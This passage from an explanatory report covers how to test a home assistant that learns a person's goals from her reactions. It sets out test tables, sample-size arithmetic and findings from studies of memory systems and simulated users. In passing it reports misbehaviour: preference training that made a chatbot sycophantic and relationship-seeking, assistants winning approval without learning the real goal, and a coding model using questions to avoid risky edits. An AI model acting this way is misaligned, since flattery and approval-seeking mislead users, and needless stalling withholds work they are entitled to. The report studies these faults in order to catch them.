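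For the kitchen, a reasonable compromise is for assistants to share the model of how people react, but not the conclusion about what a customer wants. The company could ask a sample of customers what they had wanted on particular evenings, and use the answers to estimate how often people object under each goal. Every assistant would start with those rates and a 60% probability that a new customer wants her table cleared. After that, only her own reactions would change its estimate of what she wants. She might be one of the 400, so asking her one question at the start is still worth the interruption.

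## Testing whether the loop works

A tester deciding whether to approve a kitchen assistant can't rely on its user seeming satisfied, because she may have given up objecting. The tester needs simulated people with known goals, or a way to learn real people's goals that doesn't depend on the reactions the assistant learns from. The tester should also write down what counts as failure before starting, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

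| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting belief | Reactions needed before the assistant stops acting on the wrong goal | Still acting on it after 20 evenings | Bad reaction model, double counting or lock-in |
| Fading objections | The same, with people who object less each evening | The same | Treating tiredness as approval |
| Goal not on the list | Evenings until the assistant reports a poor fit or asks an open question | Neither within 20 evenings | Misspecified hypothesis space |
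| Goal changes midway | Evenings until the assistant follows the new goal | More than 14, or switching after a single exception | Old evidence that never loses weight |
| Stated confidence | How often the assistant is right when it is 90% sure | Right for fewer than 84 people in 100 | Overconfidence |
| Check without reactions | What people say a week later, or when they read the inferred goal | More than 9 people in 100 say it acted against their wishes | Winning approval without finding the goal |
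| Assistant that doesn't learn | Value to the person over 30 evenings | No better than asking her once | Learning that isn't worth having |

The time limits suit the kitchen, where a mistake is cheap. An assistant that could do more harm needs stricter ones.

### How many people to test

Each person counts as one trial, however many evenings are tested, because the same person's evenings resemble each other. Suppose the tester would accept an assistant that fails 5% of people but wants to reject one that fails 15%. With 100 people, a good rule is to approve the assistant if it fails at most nine of them. This rule wrongly rejects the 5% assistant 2.8% of the time and wrongly approves the 15% assistant 5.5% of the time. With 20 people and a limit of one failure, those error rates rise to 26% and 18%. Even zero failures among 20 people proves little, since an assistant that fails 14% of people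 would achieve that about one time in twenty.

Comparing two assistants takes more people, because both failure rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed with each assistant is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 5% and p₂ at 15%, n is about 140. A workable plan for the kitchen would then be:

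1. Run each of the first four tests on 1,000 simulated people, who cost almost nothing, and allow at most 100 failures per test. Check the assistant's confidence on the same people.
2. Put the assistant in 100 real homes for a month, ask people about it a week later, and allow at most nine failures.
3. If it passes, recruit 280 new households and randomly give half of them the learning assistant and half the simpler one.

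### Wrong beliefs and fading objections

In the first test, the tester sets the assistant's belief that people want their papers cleared to 95%, then pairs it with simulated people who want them left. A short program can stand in for these people by objecting at a chosen rate. That rate should come from real households, not from the assistant's own reaction model.

| How often the person objects | How often the assistant expects objections | Still clearing after 10 evenings | Still clearing after 20 evenings |
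|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| 40% | 90% | 47% | 40% |
| 40% at first, falling by 3 points an evening to 10% | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The assistant with the accurate reaction model typically needs four reactions to recover, counting silences, and passes easily. The assistant that expects too many objections fails. The assistant in the last row has the right model on the first evening but still fails, because most people who haven't corrected it within ten evenings have almost stopped trying. To pass, it would need to use other evidence as well as objections.

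The tester should also try the opposite mistake, where people want the table cleared but the assistant starts out 95% sure they don't. The original kitchen assistant fails all of these trials because of lock-in.

### Goals that are missing or have changed

To test whether an assistant notices that a person's goal is missing from its list, the tester can simulate people who want their bills left and their newspapers cleared, and must include evenings with each kind of paper. The tester should run the same test on people whose goal is on the list and count the false alarms. Otherwise an assistant could pass by asking everybody an open question every week.

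A changed goal can be just as hard to notice. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) built a goal change into a simulated online shop where a language model had to buy products in a "warm colour". The shop first scored yellow as the warm colour, then red. The instructions and web pages stayed the same, so only the score revealed the change.

Yin and Du's method, GLOVE, can be added to existing memory systems. It compares each result with stored results of the same action in the same situation. After repeated surprises, it tries the action several more times and replaces the old records. These are the scores with GPT-4o:

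| Memory system | Before the change | After the change | After the change, with GLOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 87.5 | – |
| Plain storage and retrieval | 100 | 75 | 93.8 |
| MemoryBank, which gradually forgets | 100 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| Voyager, which refines its records using feedback | 98.8 | 75 | 98.8 |
| Generative Agents, which reflects on its records | 98.8 | 75 | 75 |

Before the change, every memory system beat having no memory, and afterwards every one did worse. GLOVE then corrected all of them except Generative Agents, which it didn't help at all in this test. A tester who stopped before the change would have chosen one of the systems that coped worst with it.

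Yin and Du also found a clear case of lock-in during a game about crossing a frozen lake. An agent that simply overwrote old records with new ones had recorded that moving down led into a hole. After the map changed and the move became safe, the agent never tried it in 381 actions. It reached the goal in none of its 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for GLOVE. The test should therefore include changes that make a bad action good, as well as the reverse.

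GLOVE's repeated trials are less suitable for a person. The paper gives the number of trials α that guarantees an accurate new estimate:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

K is the number of possible outcomes, ε is the permitted error summed over all of them, and δ is the chance of exceeding that error. With two possible reactions, estimating an objection rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 220 evenings. That is a worst-case guarantee, but the usual approximation still gives about 90. GLOVE can instead suppress a doubtful memory and wait for new evidence. This suits a kitchen better, though asking her would be even faster.

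### Following preferences in a personal assistant

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) introduces MemPABench, the closest benchmark to this problem, which tests whether assistants learn how people like to be helped. For example, someone may want to approve messages to her family but let the assistant send work messages by itself. Four simulated users, based on television characters with their names removed, reveal such preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does. Each user's history has 99 sessions over four simulated months, during which five preferences change, each after something goes wrong.

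| What the assistant has to go on | Chose the right setting at the end | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | about 50% | 10.8–15.0% |
| A summary file it reads in full | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| The current preference, stated outright | about 99% | 98.3% |

Random guessing would score 45.2% in the first column, so most of these memory systems added almost nothing. On another benchmark, *PERMA* (2026), similar systems correctly answer most questions about people's tastes, so the difficulty seems specific to preferences about how to be helped.

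Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. The three search-based systems failed to retrieve it, one returning the unwanted reminder instead, and the assistant chose to send many reminders. Checking only that the objection was stored would have missed this failure, so testers have to check what the assistant does next.

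With the summary file, the assistant also misapplied preferences from one part of life to another. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant got both right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% without any memory. For the kitchen, the tester should check that the assistant doesn't apply a rule about the table to the papers on her desk.

These percentages are rough because they come from only four users, all simulated. The gap between 25.4% and 98.3% is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that these models could choose the right setting once they knew the preference.

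### Confidence, later answers and a simpler assistant

To test confidence, the tester collects one judgement per person and groups the judgements by how sure the assistant was. If the assistant really is right about 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, it would get fewer than 84 out of 100 judgements right only about 2% of the time. The kitchen assistant that expects objections 90% of the time fails this test badly. If people really object 40% of the time, it is 99.9% confident after three silent evenings but right in only 86% of those homes. The tester should also score people who rarely object as a separate group, because good results with outspoken people can hide bad ones with quiet people.

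The check that doesn't rely on reactions is the most important test in real homes, where nobody knows the true goal in advance. A week later, the tester can ask the person how the evenings went and which papers she would have kept. The assistant can also show her its inferred goal in plain words, such as "You want newspapers cleared and bills left." The tester can check whether people read these statements properly by showing a random half of the participants a deliberately wrong statement and correcting it afterwards. If people approve the wrong statements about as often as the right ones, their approval isn't evidence that the assistant inferred the right goal.

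Ratings collected straight after use are a poor test of whether the loop works. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. Training on people's preferences made the chatbot more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, and people gave higher ratings for both.

Finally, the tester should compare the assistant with simpler ones that ignore reactions. In the kitchen, with the original numbers, the expected totals over 30 evenings are:

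- 6 points for always clearing the table
- about 13 points for learning from reactions
- 17 points for asking once and following the answer, after subtracting 1 for the interruption

The loop used as the example throughout fails by this measure. It does better than a fixed habit but worse than asking a single question, because of stray objections and slow corrections. Learning from reactions becomes worthwhile when people can't answer the question accurately or later change their minds, so the comparison should include such people.

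The gains from learning about individuals can be small in practice too. The participants in PRISM-X had given their preferences two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues found that a model trained to adapt to each person did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's preferences together. Both did better than the original model and than a model given a description of the user. The model was small and had limited data on each person, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains, but a company that claims them should have to demonstrate them.

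### How far simulated users predict real ones

A program that objects 40% of the time is enough to test the loop's arithmetic. Testing a conversational assistant requires simulated users who can talk, and developers usually have a language model play them. Recent studies suggest that these simulated users are too easy to please.

The largest comparison of real and simulated users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to change approach politely when something went wrong, whereas people were more likely to complain.

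Whether simulated users object at the right moments matters even more when testing a goal-learning assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among those who replied, real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

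Real users are 2.5 times as likely to push back when the chatbot challenges their opinion as when it endorses it, while the simulator is equally likely to push back in either case. An assistant trained with that simulator could learn that objections are no evidence of whether it had contradicted the user. The simulator mostly objected when the chatbot was factually wrong, and sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models came closer to the real difference but pushed back far too often overall. Huang used language models to label the conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

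Simulated people also tend to stay when real ones would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations and found that simulated customers considered the offer after 75% of sales pitches, compared with 45% for real customers. Language models are therefore a poor choice for the fading-objections test unless the tester programs the objections to fade.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant's success with simulated and real customers at six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. So an assistant that fails with simulated customers may still work with real ones.

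The evidence for using simulators to rank assistants is more favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulators on maths tutoring and document writing, and those given a profile of the user reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements. Kirk and colleagues' simulated participants also recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. That is a serious weakness here, because a home assistant has to work out what one particular person wants.

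Training seems to work better with simulators based on real users' behaviour than with models role-playing as users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and tested them with 283 people. Training with a role-playing model brought no clear gain, as people preferred that assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages 58% of the time. The role-play version also did worse with simulators it hadn't trained with, so testing an assistant with several unfamiliar simulators can be an easy way to find some problems.

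Simulators can agree and still be wrong, however. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that six models simulating answers to opinion surveys shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between the models was more useful because it helped identify which results most needed checking with people.

A tester can reasonably use simulated users to find faults and choose between versions, but should approve an assistant only after tests with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller human test that covers every type of task, easy and hard, to see whether the main conclusions still hold. Before relying on a simulator, the tester should also check whether it objects at the same points in a conversation as real users do. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* measured this on 4,000 conversations not used in training.

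### What to watch after approval

An assistant that passes every test can still go wrong later, as people's habits and the software change. Its maker should keep asking a random sample of customers the same delayed question and compare their answers with what the assistant records.

**Falling objections.** Suppose customers object on 19% of evenings in January and 7% in March, but in both months 70% later say the evening went as they wanted. The assistant hasn't improved, so some customers have probably stopped complaining. The company should have the assistant ask more questions until the cause is clear.

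An assistant may ask fewer questions because it has learned what people want or because it has become wrongly sure, and only the delayed answers can show which. A rise in questions also needs investigating. Cursor's engineers found that their model was using questions to avoid risky edits.

If she keeps putting the papers back, the assistant should stop clearing them and ask why. Someone who wants the table cleared would make three or more stray objections in ten evenings only about 1% of the time. That still means about ten unnecessary questions in a thousand homes, which is few enough to accept in order to catch the real mistakes.

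The user should be able to view, edit and reset the goal the assistant has inferred, and see the reason for it, for instance "You want bills left, because you put them back on 3 and 9 March." If she corrects the goal, the assistant should follow the correction that same evening. She should also be able to remove one reaction, such as a guest's objection, without losing the rest.

The reset needs its own test. If it deletes only the assistant's conclusion and leaves the log of reactions, an assistant that recalculates its beliefs from that log will reach the same conclusion the next evening. After a reset, the assistant should behave exactly like a new one, starting from 60% and ignoring everything before the reset. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory that records how a user's preferences change and what she has asked it to forget. Its developers test each new version of the software around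 that memory on users they didn't develop it with, which is a good rule for updates to any assistant that learns.

If the company has also trained a shared model on her reactions, resetting the assistant in her kitchen won't remove their influence from that model. The company should tell her this before she agrees to share her reactions.
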